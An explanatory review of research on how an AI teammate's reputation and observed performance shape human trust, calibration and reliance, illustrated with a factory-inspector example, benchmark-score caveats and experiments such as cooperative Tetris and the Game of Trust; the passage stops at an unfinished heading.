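# Reputation and observed performance in trust between people and AI teammates

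## Trust, reputation and calibration: definitions and measures

An AI teammate is a program or robot that shares a task with a person and makes some of the decisions. The person seldom fully understands how it works, and so has to judge it by what other people have said about it and by what it does while they work together. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined how each of these affects trust, and what happens when they conflict.

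Suppose Ruth, a factory inspector who sorts metal castings into sound and cracked, gets an AI teammate that examines the same castings by camera. Her supervisor tells her it is excellent and that it judged 95% of castings correctly in earlier tests. Ruth then watches it judge ten castings, and a pressure test shows that it got three wrong. She now has to decide how much to expect of it and whether to let it sort the next batch alone, and deciding one does not settle the other.

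### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that extended research on trust between people to trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Both conditions are necessary. Ruth would not need to trust anybody's verdict if she could pressure-test every casting at no cost, or if cracked castings harmed no one.

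Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and some researchers use the word for the risky act itself. Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classify trust as an attitude and reliance, the act of following an agent's advice or leaving a task to it, as a behaviour. They separate the two because anyone who infers trust directly from behaviour will attribute to trust what comes from workload or self-confidence.

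Trust and reliance can easily differ. Ruth may trust the camera and still not use it, because setting it up takes five minutes and she has only four castings left, or because she trusts her own eyes more. On a night shift with six hundred castings and no colleague, she may distrust it and use it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, also note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Such reliance can be sensible. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes situations in which a person does well to leave a task to an AI system that performs it worse than they would, because this frees their attention for something more important.

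### Where reputation and performance come in

Reputation is information about an agent that a person receives from others before working with it. Observed performance is the agent's successes and failures that the person sees while working with it. Both can describe the same quantity, in which case they differ only in who observed it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, distinguish stated accuracy (the share of correct answers that people are told the agent achieved in earlier tests) from observed accuracy (the share it achieves in the tasks they have shared with it). For example, the agent Ruth has a stated accuracy of 95% and an observed accuracy of 70%.

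Reputation includes non-numerical information, such as a supervisor's word "excellent", gossip, and other users' reports of their experience. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) studied such reports with a pet-feeding robot in *The Development of Overtrust*. Lee and See also include the standing of a role. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title.

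Reputation can also include information that Ruth would not get from watching the system check ten castings. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a machine: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Ruth can observe performance directly, but she has to infer process and purpose. If her plant casts aluminium and a supervisor mentions that the developers built the system for iron castings, she learns something about its purpose that she might otherwise take weeks to work out. Lee and See report that trust tends to be robust when it rests on several bases and volatile when it rests on one. If so, trust based only on a test score should be comparatively easy to upset.

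Trust in an AI teammate depends on the person and the setting as well as on reputation and observed performance. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation and sorted the influences on trust into three layers (summarised in Okamura and Yamada, 2020, *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*). Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's current state, such as the difficulty of the task, the workload or a bad mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Initial learned trust exists before the person has used the system, and dynamic learned trust forms during use.

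Reputation enters through initial learned trust, and observed performance through dynamic learned trust. This division is not quite exact. A supervisor can repeat her praise in the third week, and Ruth's years with an older camera system will shape her initial trust although nobody reported them to her. Disposition is also less of a problem than one might expect. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, so trusting people are apparently not necessarily inattentive. Lee and See add that disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous, and matters less as people get to know the agent.

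### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the agent can do. It can be quantified if we treat trust as the person's estimate of the probability that the agent will succeed, as Okamura and Yamada do. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines trust as a belief about the other party's trustworthiness. Treating trust as a belief drops Lee and See's distinction between trust, which they consider an attitude, and the beliefs it is based on, but it puts trust and capability on the same scale.

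Suppose Ruth's teammate is right in 80% of cases over the long run. Her trust is calibrated if she estimates its accuracy at 80%. She overtrusts it if she believes the 95% her supervisor quoted, and undertrusts it if the three failures lower her estimate to 60%.

The target for Ruth's trust is the agent's long-run accuracy of 80%, which she cannot see, rather than the 70% she observed. If errors are independent, an agent with 80% accuracy will get three or more wrong in about 32% of runs of ten, compared with about 1% for an agent with 95% accuracy. Her ten castings therefore give her good reason to doubt the 95% figure but little reason to settle on 70%.

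Overtrust leaves her unprepared for errors. In 100 castings, she expects five wrong answers and gets twenty. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned. In a case that Ullrich and colleagues recount, the overtrust came largely from reputation. A Tesla driver in China hit a parked car while paying no attention to the traffic. The promotion of the cars had led him to think his was self-driving, but it was only partially automated. Other customers there said that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do.

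If Ruth undertrusts the camera, she expects forty wrong answers when there will be twenty, so she rechecks sound work or does all of it herself. Lee and See cite operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Undertrust can also perpetuate itself because, as Okamura and Yamada point out, people recalibrate only in response to new evidence, and they may have to change their behaviour to get any. If Ruth has switched the camera off, she can't see that it performs better than she expects.

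The harm done by misjudging an agent's accuracy depends on how well the person would do the task alone, so Okamura and Yamada take the person's own ability into account. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, and Ruth, who knows her own accuracy, gives a batch of 100 castings to whichever of the two she thinks is better. If she is right 90% of the time but believes the agent is right 95% of the time, she hands over the batch and gets 80 correct answers instead of 90. If she is right 75% of the time but believes the agent is right 60% of the time, she keeps the work and gets 75 instead of 80. If she is right 75% of the time and believes the agent is right 95% of the time, she hands over the batch, which is the better choice despite her overestimate. Okamura and Yamada's working definition does not count this last case as overtrust, because it requires the agent to be worse than the person.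 The overestimate may still do harm elsewhere, for instance by leading her to drop her spot checks.

A single percentage can also hide variation in an agent's reliability. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, people used a simulated drone to look for potholes, and its automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. Someone who put its accuracy at 80% throughout would have undertrusted it in good weather and overtrusted it in bad. That person's trust would have low temporal specificity, which is Lee and See's term for the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. Lee and See also call for functional specificity, meaning trust that distinguishes between an agent's functions, which would matter if Ruth's camera were excellent on large castings but hopeless on small ones.

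### Four measures

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers either ask people about it or infer it from what they do.

Researchers measure self-reported trust with questionnaires. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, uses a typical set of six statements, such as "I can depend on the AI", which people rate on a seven-point scale. Yin and colleagues used a single question at the end of the session, asking people how much they had trusted the algorithm in each half of the work, from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it"). People answering such a question have to remember how much they trusted the algorithm, and what they have learned since may affect their answer.

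The delegation rate is the share of tasks that a person hands to the agent when they could do them themselves. Delegation is one form of reliance, and Okamura and Yamada recorded it as a choice between an "Auto" and a "Manual" button at each point on the drone's route. The rate shows whether people think the agent is better than they are, but not how good they think it is. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Piotr both think the camera is right 70% of the time, but Ruth puts her own accuracy at 80% and Piotr puts his at 60%. If each of them picks whichever seems better, Ruth delegates nothing and Piotr delegates everything, even though they trust the camera equally.

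Agreement fraction and switch fraction suit work in which the agent gives advice and the person decides. For the switch fraction the person has to answer first, then see the agent's answer, then give a final one. Yin and colleagues define the two measures as follows:

- Agreement fraction = tasks in which the final answer matches the agent's, divided by all tasks.
- Switch fraction = tasks in which the person first disagreed and then changed to the agent's answer, divided by all tasks in which the person first disagreed.

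Here are ten castings each for Ruth and Piotr, neither of whom ever abandons an answer that the agent shares:

| | Ruth | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the agent's | 6 | 3 |
| First answer differs | 4 | 7 |
| Changes to the agent's answer | 1 | 4 |
| Final answer matches the agent's | 7 | 7 |
| Agreement fraction | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Switch fraction | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |

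Ruth and Piotr are equally reliant by agreement fraction. But Ruth had already reached the same answer alone on six of her seven matches, so she switched to the agent's answer only once, while Piotr switched four times. For this reason, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure. *Why not both?* (2023) provides direct evidence of the problem from an experiment in which people also rated how much they had relied on a model. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, the rating was below 3 out of 7, so those people had mostly followed their own intuition.

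The switch fraction is calculated only from disagreements, which may be few (Ruth's 0.25 is one casting out of four), and it is undefined for a person who never disagrees with the agent. One advantage is that it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued that the budget in an expert's recommendation was too high, and the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice, although nobody could say which decision was right. Raees and Papangelis found agreement fraction and switch fraction each in eight of their 22 studies. They object that neither measures appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong.

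### Why answers and actions diverge

Trust questionnaires and behavioural measures often agree. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the trust ratings and the two fractions led to much the same conclusions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.796 to 0.949 between people's latest trust rating and how often they switched to the AI's answer. The researchers calculated these high correlations from switch rates pooled across all interactions with the same trust rating. Pooling averages out differences between people and between tasks, so the correlations do not measure how well one person's rating predicts that person's next decision.

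The link between trust and reliance looks looser on single decisions. In *Why not both?*, trust ratings were only 5.51% higher in the trials where people switched to the model's answer, while reliance ratings were 33.11% higher. This is unsurprising given Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour, in which time, effort, workload and self-confidence affect reliance after trust has formed. Habit may also affect it. Ullrich and colleagues treat a person's decision to use a robot as a proxy for trust, but they concede that people also get used to a warning light.

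The gap between trust and delegation matters for any experiment on reputation. Suppose Piotr hears bad reports of the camera and lowers his estimate of it from 90% to 70%. He still rates himself at 60%, so he goes on delegating every casting. A researcher who measured only his delegation rate would conclude that the reports had no effect on him, but a questionnaire would have shown the fall in his estimate.

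## What people expect of an automated teammate before they work with it

Ruth has expectations of the camera before she sees it judge a casting. Her supervisor's figure of 95% comes from other castings, so she has to guess whether it is right and whether it will hold for hers. She bases these guesses on her general beliefs about AI and her years with the older camera system. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) report from earlier research on teams that people who get a new teammate draw on similar past situations, general expectations, and whatever they can learn from the new setting. If so, general expectations should matter most when specific information is vague or missing.

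### Test scores

A test score is the easiest form of reputation to check against experience, since Ruth can compare the stated 95% with the 70% she observed. But a score depends on the test conditions, which people often leave out when they pass it on.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model. ARC Prize is a foundation that builds tests of AI, and ARC-AGI-3 is its set of turn-based puzzle games, which come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations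 so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The full results are as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
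| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness makes a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Neither score is the "true" one, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still far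 above Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described in July how Sol also scored much higher when its harness retained reasoning and condensed long conversations.

Suppose Ruth's plant is considering Astra for scheduling maintenance. Her managers can infer from the scores that Astra is very good at solving unfamiliar puzzles with fixed rules if it can keep its reasoning from one step to the next, so they should ask whether the product on offer allows this. They can also infer that Astra is far better than Sol at such puzzles.

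They cannot infer how often its schedules will be right. The benchmark measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes, so 62.7% is not a share of correct answers. ARC Prize also points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A maintenance schedule has to allow for unexpected breakdowns and changing orders. The model also played the games alone, so they cannot tell from the scores how well it would work with Ruth.

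The camera's 95% score needs the same scrutiny. If 95% of the castings in the earlier tests were sound, a system that labeled every casting as sound would have scored 95% without finding any cracks. Ruth would need to know how many of the test castings were cracked and how many of those the camera caught.

### The standing of the source

Ruth may have no score at all, and know only that the camera comes from a respected firm or that her colleagues regard it as an expert. Madhavan and her supervisor Wiegmann published an article on labels of this kind in 2007. In her dissertation on the same subject, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, Madhavan (2005) had people screen airline luggage with the help of an adviser. The adviser was either human or automated, labelled either an "expert" or a "novice", and either accurate or inaccurate. People could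 learn how accurate it was only by working with it.

People depended more on a "novice" machine than on a "novice" human. This fits the idea that people use general expectations when they lack specific information. The word "novice" gives little reason to rely on anybody, but people seem to have assumed that a machine would be competent anyway. The preference for machines did not hold for "experts". When an "expert" machine made errors, people's dependence on it fell significantly relative to their dependence on an "expert" human. One possible reason is that people expect a machine not to err, especially one described as an expert.

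The effect of the label "expert" therefore depended on whether the adviser was a machine or a person, and on what the adviser then did. People's trust ratings, which Madhavan collected afterwards, did not match their behaviour. They always reported more trust in automation than in humans, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the drop in reliance on the "expert" machines.

A company's name or a place on a leaderboard might work like the label "expert", but people may already have used the company's other products or may suspect it of overselling this one. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model its "most aligned model" and says that users can delegate tasks with greater confidence. OpenAI knows the model better than any outsider does, but it also profits if people delegate more.

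An independent tester has no product to sell, so its claims should be more credible. In an endorsement on the launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. ARC Prize states in its report that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness, but the endorsement does not mention the harness. Readers who trust ARC Prize will be right to believe the figure, but they may wrongly assume it holds under all conditions.

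### Descriptions and names

Other descriptions concern an agent's motives or intended use rather than its accuracy. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave everyone the same chatbot but first told some people that it had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. Those who perceived a caring motive found the chatbot more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

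The introduction did not change the chatbot, yet people's beliefs about its motives were linked to how well they thought it performed. If Ruth hears that the camera's developers care about inspectors, she may judge the same ten verdicts more favorably. Reputation can then affect her trust both before the work begins and during it, by changing how she interprets what she sees.

A weakness of this evidence is that it compares people who perceived a caring motive with people who did not, rather than comparing the groups that the researchers randomly assigned to read different introductions. Enjoying the conversation might have led some people to decide that the chatbot cared. Random assignment rules out such explanations only if the researchers compare people by the introduction they read, regardless of what they came to believe.

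A description also influences people's judgement more easily when there is no clear right answer, such as when they rate a chatbot's empathy. Ruth can check with a pressure test whether a casting was cracked, so a favourable description of the camera should have less influence on her count of its mistakes.

A product's name can also serve as a description. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the name of Tesla's driver assistance system, "Autopilot", could encourage drivers to think they did not need to monitor the car, although they had to be ready to take over at any time. Videos that people posted of themselves playing games or sleeping at the wheel may have strengthened that impression. This example cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the same drivers had also seen the videos and driven the car themselves.

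### The bare fact that it is an AI

People usually know that a teammate is a machine, even if they have heard nothing else about it. To find out how much this knowledge matters, researchers can give people identical information about a teammate and change only whether it is a human or an AI.

Georganta and Ulfert ran an online study with 127 people, most of them students. Participants imagined that they were the marketing expert in a five-member team organising a book tour. They read that the team's data analyst had moved to another project and that "Dawn" would take over. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a human for 68. Dawn's online portfolio was otherwise the same. It listed an award for the best data analyst of 2023 and feedback from colleagues who praised Dawn's efficiency and reliable results. Participants therefore knew of Dawn's excellent reputation but never saw Dawn do any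 work.

The participants then rated Dawn on three measures, using five-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence in a teammate's ability and reliability, and is the closest of the three to Lee and See's definition of trust. Affective trust is faith in a teammate's good intentions. Perceived trustworthiness covers ability, integrity and benevolence together.

| | AI | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
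| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 | not significant (p = 0.767) |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | significant (p = 0.011) |

People thus considered the AI about as competent as the human but were less inclined to believe that it meant well. The gap was about 0.5 standard deviations for affective trust and less than 0.1 for cognitive trust. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that participants judged Dawn's competence only on the information they were given, which was the same for both groups. That is plausible, but such a glowing portfolio may also have left little room for the word "AI" to affect their judgment. If the portfolio had contained only a job title, people would have had to rely on their general beliefs about AI, and the groups might have differed more.

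The experiment also found no difference between the AI and the human in what participants said they would do, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations, with options such as letting the supervisor distribute the tasks or deciding together. These options concern the whole team, so someone who trusted Dawn completely could still prefer that the supervisor decide. The average score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most answers were near the bottom whether Dawn was an AI or a human. The scores were also nearly unrelated to all three trust ratings, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.07. Georganta and Ulfert say that they measured intentions in an imaginary team.

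In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, people solved chess puzzles and designed trusses (load-bearing frames) with an AI teammate, but the researchers told some of them that it was human. People accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they believed it was an AI. The teammate's performance affected how well the pair did, while its supposed identity had no significant effect.

These results are easier to reconcile if the word "AI" changes different expectations by different amounts, rather than raising or lowering trust as a whole. Most people expect a computer to be able to solve chess puzzles, and Madhavan's participants gave even "novice" machines the benefit of the doubt. It is much less obvious that a computer cares about a colleague's problems. Ruth mostly needs the camera to find cracks, so lower affective trust may matter little to her, but it could matter to someone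 who has to tell a teammate about a mistake.

### What the meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate how strongly two things are related. The published meta-analyses of trust in machines do not show whether trust is more strongly related to reputation or to performance.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) is mainly of historical interest now because its correlations came from only ten studies. Trust correlated at 0.34 with the robot's performance, meaning factors such as its reliability and false alarm rate. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The correlations with characteristics of the person and of the environment were 0.09 and 0.11, and could have been zero given the small number of studies. Performance therefore mattered more than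 the other factors examined, which did not include reputation. The search terms included "prior experience" and "failure rate" but not reputation, and the analysis covered only studies in which people had watched a robot or interacted with it.

A later meta-analysis from the same research group, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), covered AI more broadly. It used 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The predictors included reliability, but also anthropomorphism (how human the AI seems) and some other factors unrelated to performance. In *Trust in AI*, a talk about these findings, Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research "threadbare" and named human-AI teaming as one of the most neglected areas. He also warned that people could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems,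 which follows if trust depends partly on things other than performance.

Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, a doctoral thesis, combined 592 effect sizes from 120 studies. Its correlations with trust, corrected for measurement error, include these:

| | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the information the AI gives | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
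| Anthropomorphism | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

The correlation for performance is lower than one might expect. Yu estimates that the true correlation lies between −0.09 and 0.56 in 80% of settings, so performance matters far more in some settings than in others.

Yu's category of performance includes not only observed performance but also "performance expectancy", the belief that an AI will help a person do better, which somebody could easily get from a sales brochure. Some of the effect listed under performance in the table may therefore come from reputation. Yu's closest equivalent to a separate measure of reputation is social influence, the degree to which a person believes that people important to them think they should use AI. Social influence overlaps with what Ruth hears from her supervisor, but it concerns whether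 she should use the camera, not how good the camera is.

Even separate figures for reputation and performance would not show how much weight Ruth gives to each. Suppose that everybody sets their trust exactly halfway between an agent's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy, and that the two vary independently. Let s be the standard deviation of stated accuracy across the people in a study, and o the standard deviation of observed accuracy. Since the two weights are equal, they cancel out, and

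correlation of trust with observed accuracy = o / √(o² + s²).

If researchers vary a teammate's observed accuracy by 15 percentage points and its stated accuracy by 5, trust correlates at 0.95 with observed accuracy and at 0.32 with stated accuracy. If other researchers vary stated accuracy by 15 points and observed accuracy by 5, the two correlations swap. People in both studies weigh the evidence in the same way, and the results differ only because the two studies varied each kind of accuracy by different amounts.

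The same problem affects experiments that compare a good system with a bad one. The experiments in the 2011 meta-analysis changed trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations across all the factors that researchers manipulated. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested a trust questionnaire on a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and an app for medical diagnosis, and found differences of 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations between high-performance and low-performance versions. A researcher can produce a larger effect by making the good system better or the bad one worse, so these larger differences don't show that people have started to care more about performance.

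*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, measured both prior trust and the effect of advice quality in the same people, using a series of fictional cases. The clinicians rated their trust in each recommendation before they received feedback. They rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than correct ones, so they presumably noticed that something was wrong. Each additional point of initial trust was associated with ratings only 0.07 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.26. Even at the top of that interval, initial trust would have to differ by about three points to match the effect of a wrong recommendation.

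However, the statistical model also included the clinicians' intention to use AI, which did predict their trust. The two measures probably overlap, so some of the apparent effect of intention may be due to initial trust. Initial trust reflects disposition and past experience as well as reputation. To separate these influences, researchers have to control both what people hear about a teammate and what they then see it do.

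## Teamwork experiments that vary reputation and performance

Researchers can control both reputation and performance with a factorial experiment. They give half of the participants a good report of an agent and the other half a bad one. They then pair half of each group with an agent that plays well and the rest with one that plays badly. Good and bad play follow each report equally often, so the researchers can estimate the effects of reputation and performance separately.

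### A cooperative Tetris game

In *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans’ Trust towards an Artificial Agent*, Becker, Spannagl and colleagues (2025) had 253 people play a cooperative version of Tetris, a puzzle game in which players fit differently shaped pieces together to fill rows. The participants' partner was a virtual agent with a high or low reputation and high or low performance.

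*An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust* (Becker, 2024), a conference abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, describes the procedure. In each turn, the player could choose one of four pieces and place it without time pressure, or delegate the choice of piece to the agent. The researchers used these delegations as their behavioural measure of trust. They also asked players how much they trusted the agent, once immediately after they read a text about its reputation and again after they played with it.

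Before the game, people's trust reflected the agent's reputation. Once play began, the agent's performance influenced how people delegated and how much they said they trusted it afterwards, and the researchers detected no effect of reputation on either. Trust ratings changed more from before the game to after it when reputation and performance conflicted than when they agreed.

If Ruth behaved like these players, her supervisor's praise would raise her trust in the camera on the first morning. But once she had seen it at work, she would trust it about as much as an inspector who had heard it was useless and then seen it perform the same way. In an override like this, reputation no longer has a detectable effect once people have observed performance.

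The effect of the agent's skill on trust after the game also depended on how well the participant had played. One possible reason is that good players can tell more easily whether the agent has picked a useful piece. Another is that people compare the agent's choices with their own, so the same agent looks better to a weak player than to a strong one.

### How complete was the override?

Failing to detect an effect is not the same as showing that there is none, because a small effect can easily go unnoticed in an experiment of this size. With 253 people, each reputation group has about 126 members. For a simple comparison of two such groups, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is

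(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/126) ≈ 0.35 standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, or power. The researchers would detect a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations 98% of the time, but would detect a difference of 0.2 only about one time in three. Even if both groups ended the game with the same average trust, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.25 standard deviations either side of zero.

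An analysis that adjusts for the agent's performance can detect somewhat smaller differences, because it removes the variation in trust that performance causes. But the effect of reputation might last only among people whose agent played badly, perhaps because those who had heard good things about it were more willing to excuse its mistakes. That comparison would have only about 63 people in each group, and the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power would rise to 0.5 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large lasting effect of reputation and much weaker evidence against a small one.

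Trust would change more when performance conflicts with reputation even if performance only partly overrode reputation, so the larger change doesn't establish a full override. In the table's hypothetical example, people rate their trust from 0 to 100. Before the game, they give a teammate with a good reputation 70 and one with a bad reputation 50. The table shows their trust after the game, with the change in brackets, if none, half or all of the effect of reputation remains.

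| Reputation and performance | Before | After: none remains | After: half remains | After: all remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 70 | 80 (+10) | 85 (+15) | 90 (+20) |
| High, low | 70 | 40 (−30) | 45 (−25) | 50 (−20) |
| Low, high | 50 | 80 (+30) | 75 (+25) | 70 (+20) |
| Low, low | 50 | 40 (−10) | 35 (−15) | 30 (−20) |

If reputation loses all its influence, trust changes by 30 points when reputation and performance conflict and by 10 when they agree. If it loses half its influence, the changes are 25 and 15 points. The two changes are equal only if reputation loses no influence. So the finding is good evidence that reputation's influence faded, but we can't infer from it how much.

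Another possibility is that reputation never affected delegation, so there was nothing in people's behaviour for performance to override. Participants answered the first questionnaire straight after reading the reputation text, when they had little else to go on, and some may have repeated what they had just read without being prepared to act on it. Researchers could test this by asking participants to make one binding delegation decision before the agent's first move.

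Becker and colleagues suggest that reputation may influence behaviour less than expected when people have a novel tool to explore. A new tool makes people curious, so somebody who has read that the agent is poor may still delegate a piece or two to see what happens. They lose little by doing this in a game without time pressure.

Ruth could try out the camera in the same way by letting it judge castings that she was about to pressure-test anyway. But if her first decision is whether to let it clear a batch that leaves the plant that evening, she has to rely on its reputation alone, because she won't yet have had the few minutes of watching it perform that it takes to override that reputation.

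### The Game of Trust

Exploring a teammate is harder when both partners must commit before either knows what the other will do. Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018) designed the Game of Trust to study this situation in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*.

A person and an agent transcribe recorded words as a team. They can't communicate or divide up the work beforehand. Each decides how many words to transcribe, and they learn only afterwards whether the team has reached its target and how many words the other transcribed. They play five rounds, with targets of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 words.

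Each word costs the player who transcribes it 1 point. If the team reaches the target, it earns 1.75 points for every word in the target, and the players split this equally. If it falls short, it earns nothing, but both players still pay for the words they did. With a target of ten words, each player's share of the reward is 8.75 points, and some of the possible results are:

| Person's words | Agent's words | Person's payoff | Agent's payoff |
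|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.25 | 7.75 |

Participants lose one point for doing one word too many, but lose the whole reward for falling one word short. Suppose Ruth expects the agent to do either four words or five. Doing six words rather than five raises her expected score if the probability that the agent does only four is above 1/8.75, or about 11%. She could be 85% sure that the agent will do its half and still sensibly do an extra word. A person's effort is therefore an imperfect measure of trust. Hafızoğlu and Sen also asked participants to rate three statements on a five-point scale after the first, third and fifth rounds, including one about whether their teammate was fair.

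The experiment used three agents:

- The trustworthy agent does half the words in the first round. Whenever the team fails, it adds a word to its contribution for the rest of the game.
- The untrustworthy agent also starts from half, but it reduces its contribution at random moments. It is more likely to do so after a round in which the person did more than half, so it takes advantage of generosity. It goes back to about half if the team keeps failing.
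- The learner agent does half the words in the first round. After that it predicts how many words the person will do, using a statistical model of earlier players' choices, and does the rest.

The researchers analysed data from 200 people to test whether experience with one agent would affect trust in the next. In the first game, 98 played with the trustworthy agent and 102 with the untrustworthy one. All of them then played a second game with the learner.

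It did, as these results from the second game show. All the differences are statistically significant.

| | After the trustworthy agent | After the untrustworthy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after round 1 (out of 5) | 4.33 | 4.11 |
| Person's share of the target, round 2 | 53% | 59% |
| Person's share of the target, round 4 | 54% | 58% |
| Person's share of the target, round 5 | 52% | 58% |
| Surplus words in the whole game | 1.82 | 3.59 |
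| Person's total payoff | 14.45 | 10.61 |

For comparison, two players who each did exactly half in every round would finish with 18.75 points apiece.

The gap in trust ratings shrank as the game went on, which fits the idea that people rely less on earlier information as they gain experience. The gap in effort grew instead. Past experience made no significant difference to how much work people did in the first round, but it did in the second round and still did in the last. This surprised Hafızoğlu and Sen, who had expected past experience to matter most when people knew least about their new partner.

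People who had played with the untrustworthy agent may have stayed cautious whatever the learner did. But some of the lasting difference in effort may also be a response to the learner's behaviour in the second game, because the learner adjusted its effort to each person's. If a cautious player does six words out of ten and the learner predicts this, the learner does only four, so the player's caution produces the low effort she was guarding against. After the first round, the two groups were therefore no longer observing the same performance.

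These participants had past experience with another agent, much like Ruth's years with her older camera system, but nobody had told them anything about the learner, so it had no reputation. The two researchers studied reputation separately in *Reputation Based Trust In Human-Agent Teamwork Without Explicit Coordination* (2018). They used the same game but introduced the agent with a positive or negative reputation before play began. A positive reputation increased trust in the agent, and a negative one reduced it. The effect also depended on the combination of people's expertise in the game and their expectations of the agent. In both this experiment and the Tetris one, what people brought to the game affected how they used the information about their partner.

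### Why reputation may fade faster in one game than in another

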